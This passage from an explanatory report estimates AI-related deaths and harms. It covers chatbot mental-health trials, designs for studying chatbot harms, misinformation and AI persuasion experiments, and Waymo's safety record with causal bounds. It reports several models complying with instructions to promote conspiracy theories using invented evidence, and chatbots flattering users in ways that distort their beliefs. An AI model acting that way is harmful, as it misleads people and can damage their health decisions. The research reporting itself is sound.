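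Studies with no control group provide much weaker evidence. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Their symptoms of depression fell by nearly one standard deviation within ten weeks, normally a large effect, but without a control group nobody can tell how much they would have improved anyway. More than half of the participants followed a pattern the team classed as not responding.

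User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of those in a national survey of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery. Sharma and colleagues give a reason to take that warning seriously: users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the tool had rated as potentially distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions.

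Together, the trials make it likely that some purpose-built chatbots relieve mild or moderate symptoms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the improvement in depression as small to moderate. The trials don't show that ChatGPT prevents suicides. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The Therabot trial was also far too small to measure deaths. Even if its 210 participants had ten times the average suicide risk, the expected number of suicides in four weeks would be about 0.015.

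### Studies that could settle the question

No study published by late 2026 seems to have measured the effect of chatbots on suicide deaths across a whole population. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, mostly theoretical discussions, tests of chatbots on written cases, and correlational studies.

The simplest design, a randomised trial with suicide as the outcome, would need too many people to detect small effects. At 9 deaths per 100,000 a year, a trial would have to follow about 38 million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in risk. Detecting a 1% change would take about 3.5 billion people. Researchers will probably have to use a surrogate outcome, meaning something more common that can be measured now and stands in for a later harm.

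#### Following adolescents over time

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. Researchers would enrol only those never diagnosed with depression, measure their chatbot use for a year with questionnaires and app logs, and use a standard questionnaire or a doctor's diagnosis to identify who became depressed. They would also track earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships, because any of these could affect both chatbot use and depression. If 10% of adolescents became depressed in a year, about 30,000 participants would be enough to detect a rise to 11%, assuming half used chatbots and confounding were not a problem.

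Excluding people with a past diagnosis reduces reverse causation but doesn't remove it, since a teenager can feel miserable for months before seeing a doctor. Repeated measurements help, but they are hard to analyze because a teenager's mood in March may be partly a result of using a chatbot in February and partly a cause of using it in April. If researchers adjust for March's mood in the usual way, they remove some of the effect of February's use, but if they ignore it, they may blame April's use for a depression that was already developing.

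James Robins, who co-wrote the work on attributable fractions, helped to develop a way round this. Researchers give extra weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual for their mood, such as unhappy teenagers who hardly used one. In the weighted sample, mood no longer predicts who uses a chatbot, so users and non-users can be compared more fairly. The method works only if the researchers have measured every important factor that affects both chatbot use and depression. They would also have to decide how to treat the activities that a chatbot replaces, because an hour with a chatbot may have a different effect if it replaces sleep than if it replaces social media.

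#### Changes that users didn't choose

Parikh and colleagues suggest before-and-after studies of safety filters. These would work best if the company changed the filters at different times in different countries. If the filters changed everywhere on the same day, the results would also reflect anything else that happened that month.

Suppose a company releases a more cautious model in half the countries it serves in January and in the rest in July. By June, hospital visits for self-harm have fallen from 100 to 94 per 100,000 people in the first group and from 100 to 98 in the second. The rate fell by 2 in the second group without the new model, so the model's estimated effect in the first group is the remaining fall of 4. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can partly check against earlier years. Like any comparison between two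 versions of a chatbot, this one wouldn't show whether the chatbot does more good than harm overall.

Age limits let researchers come closer to comparing chatbots with no chatbots. If a country barred under-16s from using them, researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, before and after the law. They would have to allow for teenagers who ignore the law. If it cut use among 15-year-olds from 60% to 40%, only a fifth of all 15-year-olds would have changed their behaviour, and any effect on that fifth would look five times smaller when averaged over the whole age group.

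A national ban would affect far more people, but it would have to last long enough for any change in suicides to be detectable. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Somewhat fewer than 4,000 people die by suicide in Italy each year, or about 300 every four weeks, and chance alone could easily move that number by 30 in either direction. If 5% of Italians had been using ChatGPT and it had doubled their risk, the ban would have prevented about 15 deaths, too few to detect. A ban now would affect many more users, though some would get around it and others would switch chatbots.

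#### An exposure that keeps changing

Chatbots pose a problem for all these designs that smoke and medicines don't. Studies of cause and effect normally assume that everyone in the exposed group receives roughly the same thing, and that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both parts of it.

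Two people who use ChatGPT for an hour a day have very different exposures, because it responds to what each of them writes and may remember earlier conversations. A person with a growing delusion sees different text than a person asking for recipes, partly because of the delusion. This makes the usual question about dose, whether more use leads to more illness, hard to interpret. The model also changes during the study. A relative risk measured with GPT-4o in 2025 may be a poor estimate of the risk with GPT-6.2 Astra, so putting it into Levin's formula with this year's number of users could give a badly wrong total.

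The second half fails when one person's use affects people around them. A teenager might repeat a chatbot's advice to a friend who has never used one, or spend less time with that friend. If the friend is in the comparison group, the study will underestimate any effect the two share, or miss it altogether. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing whole schools or regions instead of individuals, but they then need many more people.

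An estimate is still possible. Even if every user had a different experience, the average effect of access to ChatGPT in a particular country and year is meaningful, and it is the quantity needed to count deaths. Estimating it would require linking records of use to medical and death records. Companies hold the records of use, and Parikh and colleagues want governments to require them to share such data, with privacy safeguards.

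## Health misinformation and AI persuasion

Facebook has given researchers records of how many people viewed each widely shared link. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used these records in a 2024 paper in *Science* to estimate how much vaccine-sceptical content discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. Researchers could apply the same method to health claims made by chatbots, although this study wasn't about AI.

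### Exposure times effect

Content changes behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it affects those who do. The method multiplies the two:

impact = number of views × average effect of one view

Facebook's records supplied the first quantity, and randomised experiments supplied the second. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the team showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. One of the experiments covered 90 articles and had 10,122 participants, according to VaccineNation.

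CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that false claims about the COVID vaccine lowered the intention to get it by 1.5 percentage points. But the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health, whether or not the headline was true. The researchers used ratings from the public and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook between January and March 2021. Together these links had 2.7 billion views among about 233 million American users.

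Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%. That is 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, the drop is about 0.056 points per user, close to the study's own estimate of 0.05. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links did less damage per view, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times, so their estimated effect was 2.28 points per user, 46 times that of the flagged links.

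One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It would have done as much damage as all of them even if each view had only a sixth of the effect. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but more than 90% of people on social media read only the headline, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

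The method assumes that a headline has the same effect in a Facebook feed as in a survey, where people are paid for their attention. It also depends on an assumption about repetition, because a tenth alarming headline may have less effect than the first. The 2.28 points are closer to gross harm than to a net effect, because most of the 2.7 billion views went to links that weren't vaccine-sceptical, and some of those links probably encouraged people to get vaccinated.

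### From lost intentions to deaths

A drop of 2.28 points among 233 million users equals about 5.3 million people who no longer intended to get vaccinated. The researchers themselves estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen this content. That is a little over half of the 5.3 million, which is plausible because people don't always do what they intend. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes Allen calling the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". Allen also told Walsh that the number of preventable deaths would be "relatively large", but didn't give a figure.

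Getting from intentions to deaths takes several more steps. In the table below, the 5.3 million comes from the study and every percentage is a guess, chosen only to show how the uncertainty grows:

| Step | Low | High | Running total | High total ÷ low total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost intentions | 5.3 million | 5.3 million | 5.3 million | 1 |
| Share that become lost vaccinations | 20% | 60% | 1.1 to 3.2 million | 3 |
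| Share of those people who get infected | 20% | 50% | 210,000 to 1.6 million | 7.5 |
| Risk of death once infected | 0.1% | 1% | 210 to 16,000 | 75 |
| Share of deaths a vaccine would have prevented | 70% | 90% | 150 to 14,000 | 96 |

The uncertainty at each step looks manageable, but the final range is too wide to be of much use. It also somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since all the guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the same guesses give a range of roughly 370 to 5,700, a factor of about 15. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the risk of death, so better data on that would help more than another experiment with headlines.

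Even with better averages, an estimate would have to account for which people the headlines put off vaccination, because the risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age. Three million unvaccinated 25-year-olds would lead to far fewer deaths than 3 million unvaccinated 75-year-olds. The estimate would also have to include people, some of whom may never have seen the headlines, who caught the virus from someone who had skipped the vaccine.

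### The retracted hydroxychloroquine estimate

One widely reported estimate from the pandemic shows how a chain like this can go wrong. *Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine during the first COVID-19 wave* (2024), by Pradelle and colleagues, put the number of hospital deaths caused by the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine at 16,990 in six countries. Doctors had given the drug to COVID-19 patients without good evidence that it worked. For each country, the calculation was essentially:

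deaths = hospital patients × share given the drug × death rate × increase in risk

The number of patients came from national and international databases. The death rates and the share of patients given the drug, which ranged from 16% to 84%, came from a review of 44 studies of hospital patients. The 11% increase in the risk of death came from an earlier meta-analysis of randomised trials. If a country had 100,000 patients, half of them got the drug and 20% died, the formula would give 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.11 = 1,100 deaths attributed to the drug. The United States accounted for 12,739 of the estimated deaths, three-quarters of the total.

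The journal retracted the paper in August 2024. According to *Hydroxychloroquine use during the first COVID-19 wave* (Beaudart, Musuamba and colleagues, 2025), the editor retracted it because the Belgian data were unreliable and the assumption that all patients received the same drug treatment was wrong. The Belgian data hardly affect the total, because Belgium accounted for only 240 of the 16,990 deaths, but the treatment assumption affects the estimate for every country.

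The 11% came mostly from two large trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY, which had 88.9% of the weight in the meta-analysis and used higher doses than the other trials. When Beaudart and colleagues separated the trials by dose, high doses raised the odds of death by 12%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 25%. At the low dose recommended in Belgium, the odds were 6% lower, but the interval ran from 44% lower to 59% higher. So we can't tell from the trials whether the low dose raised deaths, lowered them or had no effect.

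The published range of 6,267 to 19,256 deaths seems to reflect only uncertainty about how many patients got the drug. The 11% figure had its own 95% interval, from 2% to 20%. Estimated deaths are proportional to that figure, so varying it alone across its interval would give estimates from about 3,100 to about 30,900.

The retraction is disputed. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that the French society of pharmacology blamed it on pressure on the publisher, and that the researchers had been harassed online. Beaudart and colleagues also criticise the journal for not publishing the letters that had pointed out the flaws. They found no reduction in deaths at any dose of the drug and a probable increase at high doses, so withdrawing the estimate doesn't make the drug safe. The estimate came from a standard multiplication, but it relied on the faulty assumption that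 an effect measured at one dose applied to patients who had taken another.

### How strongly AI persuades

Using experiments on AI persuasion to count deaths would raise a similar problem with dose. Participants are usually paid to spend several minutes discussing one subject with a chatbot that has been told to change their minds, and few people use a chatbot that way at home.

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In an average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers combined the features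 that worked best, the estimated effect was 15.9 points.

These points measure the average shift in opinion. They don't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, because the same average could come from everybody moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

The conversation's effect looks smaller when compared with that of a 200-word message written by AI. The message moved people by about 7 points, so the conversation itself added only about 3. When the researchers contacted people again a month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If the effect of the Facebook headlines faded that much before people had to decide whether to get vaccinated, the 3 million lost vaccinations would shrink to between 1.1 and 1.3 million. In January 2021 most American adults still had weeks or months to wait for a vaccine, so fading could have mattered a lot.

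AI persuasion can also be compared with human persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Tappin considers the evidence mixed on whether AI is more persuasive than video advertisements, and argues that getting people's attention is the bigger obstacle. Far more people will watch a 30-second advertisement than will discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes.

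#### Whether falsehoods persuade as well as facts

In Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims.

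In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had much the same effect. One participant's confidence that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chatbot supplied invented evidence.

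A later experiment gave newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Attempted to do so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people ended up believing the theory less. So a developer's choices can reverse the effect, at least when the request is this obvious. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently.

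Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, without making it detectably worse at arguing against them. It could still mislead people with selected facts. Checking whether each claim was true would have missed much of the problem, as with the *Chicago Tribune* headline.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. But the researchers gave the correction immediately, and someone misled at home may never get one.

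#### Health, and actions as well as opinions

Findings about AI persuasion on politics and conspiracy theories may not carry over well to health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, with separate experiments on public policy, finance and health. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the study compared a conversation with slanted text. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but its effects differed between topics and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it persuaded. The researchers kept the stakes low because they couldn't ethically cause the "significant harm" that the EU's ban on manipulative AI addresses.

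Fewer experiments have measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament after talking to a chatbot. In two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

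Changes in attitudes were only weakly correlated with signatures across versions of the chatbot (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, the experiments could have missed even a fairly strong correlation, so they don't prove that attitudes are irrelevant to signing. But the conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who disagreed with the petition, and mainly got signatures from people who already supported it. If vaccines are similar, a chatbot that argues against vaccination might have its biggest effect on parents who were already reluctant, and a survey of beliefs could miss that effect.

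Signing a petition takes a minute and costs almost nothing. The researchers themselves name vaccination as a higher-stakes decision that still needs testing.

### Chatbots that encourage vaccination

Other trials have used chatbots to encourage vaccination, and a count of harms would have to weigh the benefits of such chatbots against the damage. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were not known to have had the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. They randomly assigned the parents to talk to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, read an official health leaflet or receive nothing.

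The chatbot's standard version raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no intervention, a chattier version by 0.33, and the leaflet by 0.53. After 45 days the chatbots' effect had disappeared, but the leaflet still had a modest effect. None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. About 11% of parents assigned to a chatbot started that part of the study but didn't finish it, compared with 3% of the others, which is a small sign that it would be hard to hold people's attention without paying them.

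*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a better result from a Chinese trial of 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15. Whole school classes were randomly assigned to two weeks with a chatbot or to usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. That is about 69 extra girls vaccinated or booked among the 1,294 parents offered the chatbot. Those parents were also much more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%).

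The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Two weeks is much more exposure than three minutes, and "usual care" is easier to outperform than a good leaflet. The Chinese trial also counted appointments, some of which parents may not have kept. In a third trial, *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, the chatbot improved people's knowledge and attitudes about vaccines but didn't significantly reduce their hesitancy, a result somewhere between the other two.

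These results are evidence against assuming that a change in belief will change behaviour, for good or ill. Multiplying the 0.48 from the HPV trial by millions of parents could produce a large estimate of prevented cancers, even though the trial found no increase in vaccination. An estimate of deaths from AI misinformation based only on changed beliefs would have the same flaw.

### What an estimate for AI would need

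None of these experiments on AI estimates deaths. They give a fair idea of how strongly a chatbot can persuade someone who talks to it, but estimating deaths would require three other quantities that they don't measure.

The first is exposure. Allen, Watts and Rand could look up how often people had viewed each link, but conversations with chatbots are private, and nobody outside the companies can count how many contain a health falsehood. AI-written posts on social media are public but often unlabeled. Polls of how many people ask chatbots about their health don't measure this exposure either, because hardly any of those people would have been talking to a chatbot instructed to mislead them.

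Researchers would also need to know how many people would have seen a human-made falsehood anyway. In an experiment with about 620 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made misinformation in how they affected people's reasoning. If the two are equally persuasive, AI adds harm only by increasing the number of falsehoods people see. Suppose AI-written posts get 10 million views and every 1,000 views prevent one vaccination, for a total of 10,000 lost vaccinations. People have limited time to scroll, so some of those views would replace views of human posts. If 8 million of them replaced views of equally misleading human posts, the net loss would be only 2,000 vaccinations.

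The third missing quantity is how often a changed belief leads someone to refuse a vaccine or stop a treatment. A petition can't measure this. The two HPV trials show that it may depend heavily on the setting.

Even a small benefit from accurate answers could outweigh serious harm from misleading ones. Suppose 20 million people ask a chatbot about a vaccine, and 2% of them get a misleading answer that makes them 5 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated. That would mean 20,000 fewer vaccinations. If accurate answers made the other 98% just 0.2 points more likely to get vaccinated, they would add 39,200 vaccinations, for a net gain of 19,200. If the effect of the accurate answers wore off before anybody acted on it, as may have happened in the HPV trial, there would be a net loss of 20,000. A trial would need roughly 2 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference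 of 0.2 points, even with access to everyone's vaccination records.

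## Driverless cars: deaths caused and deaths prevented

In most of the cases so far, researchers could estimate how many people a system had harmed but couldn't name them. With driverless cars, nobody can name the people who benefit. When a driverless car kills someone, the police identify the victim. Elaine Herzberg died in Arizona in 2018 after an Uber test car, driving itself with a human supervisor on board, hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. But nobody can identify a pedestrian who is alive because a driverless car braked sooner than a human would have. Researchers can estimate how many such people there are only by comparing actual crashes with those expected from human drivers.

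### Waymo's record to June 2026

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets:

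| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals, calculated from those counts, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.)

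The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, has made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of crashes that somebody would probably have reported to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with a non-fatal injury were 81% less frequent (interval 68% to 89%). The method is independent of Waymo, but the mileage and crash reports come from the company.

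### How the human benchmark is built

Nobody records how often human drivers crash on exactly the trips Waymo makes, so Waymo estimates the rate from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The resulting human rate varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

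For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. They don't add unreported crashes, and they cover the wider urban area instead of concentrating on the busy streets that Waymo serves. They also leave out many of Waymo's minor crashes, so both methods still show about 80% fewer injury crashes overall for Waymo. But over 271.3 million miles, the IIHS rates imply about 330 fewer injury crashes, while Waymo estimates 841.

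Other choices change the percentage itself:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Which Waymo crashes to count (IIHS data) | All 372 relevant reports: 83% more crashes than humans | Only the 25 clearly worth reporting to police: 88% fewer |
| Unreported human injury crashes | Added to the human rate: 82% fewer | Left out: 74% fewer |
| Age of human-driven cars (insurance claims for injuries) | All cars: 92% fewer | Newest cars: 90% fewer |
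| Waymo cars with nobody inside | Counted as they are: 82% fewer | Adjusted to match occupied cars: about 75% fewer |

The first row shows why a raw count of Waymo's crashes is misleading. For most of the period, federal rules required the company to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would ignore. Teoh and colleagues read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their main result includes 25 clear cases and 39 "maybe" cases. This judgement is subjective, but the alternative, adjusting the human rate, relies on a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and the true share may differ between cities.

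Comparing Waymo with older cars could overstate its safety advantage because newer cars have better safety equipment, but the effect seems small. The figures in the third row come from an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

A more important factor is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries.

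The kind of driver is harder to adjust for. The human rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA objects to judging Waymo by that standard in the headline of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober drivers alone. Both positions are reasonable, but to match Waymo, sober, attentive drivers would need to have serious crashes at about a twentieth of the average rate, which seems unlikely.

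When counting lives, as with chatbots, the right baseline is what would have happened without the Waymo trip. A Waymo might replace a drunk driver, a careful taxi driver, a bus or a night at home. If it replaces a night at home, every crash it has is an extra one, and Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that total travel would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. By Waymo's own figures, the margin is wider. A million miles that replace human driving prevent 3.1 injury crashes and a million additional miles cause 0.67, so Waymo would have to add more than four miles for every mile it replaced.

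The comparison omits some harms. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a tree, the crash wouldn't count, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company excludes such crashes because police data on human drivers exclude them too. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out part of the gross harm. Any harm caused by a robotaxi blocking an ambulance would also be missing.

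### Too few miles to compare deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles may be too few to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles studied, so we can learn almost nothing from Waymo's record of none. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have had about six.

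Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately. Its table lists only three crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were the same as the human rate, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes and a less than 2% chance of one or none. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on one or two crashes.

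The distance driverless cars must drive to show that they reduce fatal crashes depends on how much safer they are. If they prevent 80% of fatal crashes, about 330 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing a reduction, but if they prevent half, the same chance would require a little over a billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so its total may already have passed 330 million.

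Until then, serious injuries have to serve as a surrogate outcome for deaths. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, though a system could in principle avoid ordinary crashes and still fail in rare, unusually deadly ways.

### What a perfect trial would leave unknown

Suppose researchers could assign a million people to live for a year among human drivers and a million similar people to live among driverless cars. Ten people die in the first group and three in the second. Driverless cars would then save a net seven lives per million people, but they might still kill some people who would otherwise have lived.

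Each person in a group of a million would have one fate with human drivers and another with driverless cars. Let *a* be the number who would die either way. Since ten die with human drivers, 10 − *a* people would die only with human drivers, and these are the people the new cars save. Since three die with driverless cars, 3 − *a* would die only with driverless cars, and these are the people the new cars kill who would otherwise have lived. The number who die either way can't be less than zero or more than three, so:

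- between 7 and 10 people are saved
- between 0 and 3 people are killed who would otherwise have lived

The difference is always seven. The trial can't reveal *a*, because nobody lives through the same year twice.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive general bounds on the share of people saved. If *h* is the risk of death with human drivers and *s* the risk with the new system, that share lies between max(0, *h* − *s*) and min(*h*, 1 − *s*). Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the matching bounds for the share harmed. Without further information about the people involved, these are max(0, *s* − *h*) and min(*s*, 1 − *h*). Both sets of bounds are as tight as the data allow, however large the trial.

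For Waymo's table, this means that its cars caused between zero and three serious crashes that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and prevented between 55 and 58. The 58 is an estimate, so the second range should be wider. The cars can't have caused more than three serious crashes because they were involved in only three. Chatbots have no such low limit, because many of their users would die each year even without them, and the deaths that do occur could include any number that a chatbot caused.

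#### Evidence that would narrow the bounds

Driverless cars make some mistakes that people rarely make, so it is hard to defend the assumption that they never kill anyone who would have survived with a human driver. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. It is the quickest way to get a single number, and it would mean exactly seven people saved and none killed.

Kallus divides people into groups using information from before the trial. Suppose the ten deaths with human drivers were eight car occupants and two pedestrians, and all three deaths with driverless cars were pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would then have risen from two to three, so the driverless cars must have killed at least one person who would otherwise have lived. The range for such deaths narrows from 0–3 to 1–3. Dividing people by age or neighbourhood will rarely lower the upper limit, though, because almost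 everybody survives the year with human drivers, even in a dangerous neighbourhood, and any of the three people who died could have been one of those survivors.

Tian and Pearl also show that the ranges can be narrowed with data on what happens when people choose for themselves. Suppose one person in a million dies when everybody can choose how to travel. If the whole million had ridden with human drivers, ten would have died, so at least nine are alive because they chose the driverless car. By the same reasoning, at least two are alive because they avoided it. The ranges shrink to 9–10 saved and 2–3 killed. This works best for passengers, since pedestrians can't choose who drives past them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten such bounds further when researchers know part of the causal mechanism.

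For road crashes, the most useful evidence is probably a reconstruction of each one. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). He might well have died even if a person had been driving the Waymo, in which case he belongs among those who would die with or without driverless cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

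Researchers can also replay fatal human crashes with a simulated driverless car in place of one of the drivers. When Waymo did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If a replay of the ten deaths in the example showed that one person would have died anyway, *a* would be 1, so nine people were saved and two were killed. But a simulation depends on guesses about how everyone else on the road would have reacted, and in this one Waymo was testing its own product.

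### The case for not waiting

A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, modelled what happens if driverless cars go on sale when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, compared with waiting years for much safer ones. As Waymo summarises the result, deploying earlier prevented more harm. The argument needs several premises:

1. The early cars are safer than the driving they replace.
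2. While everyone waits, people go on driving and dying at the old rate.
3. Selling the early cars doesn't delay the much safer ones, and experience on the road may bring them sooner.
4. A death in a driverless car counts the same as a death caused by a human driver.

In a hypothetical country with 40,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year. If the country instead waited ten years for cars that are 90% safer, 4,000 people would die whom the early cars would have saved. With early deployment, however, 3,600 identifiable people would die each year in crashes involving driverless cars, and no one could identify the 400 who were saved.

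The Governors Highway Safety Association represents state road safety offices. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

One objection is that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part in an experiment. But they never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, so lack of consent can't by itself make the driverless car the worse option. The objection has more force when a system protects its passengers at the expense of people outside, because the people who bear the new risk are then not the ones who accepted it. Waymo's figures show no sign of that, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The IIHS data can't confirm the result for cyclists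 because Waymo had only three reportable crashes with them, and the interval runs from 62% fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many.

Whether driverless cars reduce deaths also depends on how safely the people who switch would have driven. A car 10% safer than the average driver is more dangerous than a careful driver. If the drivers who switched in the invented country had been twice as safe as average, their driving would have caused 2,000 deaths a year. The new cars would raise that to 3,600, making the first premise false.

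Public trust bears on the third premise. Suppose a bad crash turns the public against driverless cars and delays the 90% safer version. Each year of delay would mean 3,200 more deaths, because that version would save 3,600 lives a year and the early one only 400. A delay of more than 15 months would therefore cancel the lives saved by ten years of early deployment. This makes the argument much weaker for cars that are barely safer than human drivers. It is far stronger for cars with Waymo's record on city streets, because waiting would give up a large benefit every year.

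### The suspension of Cruise

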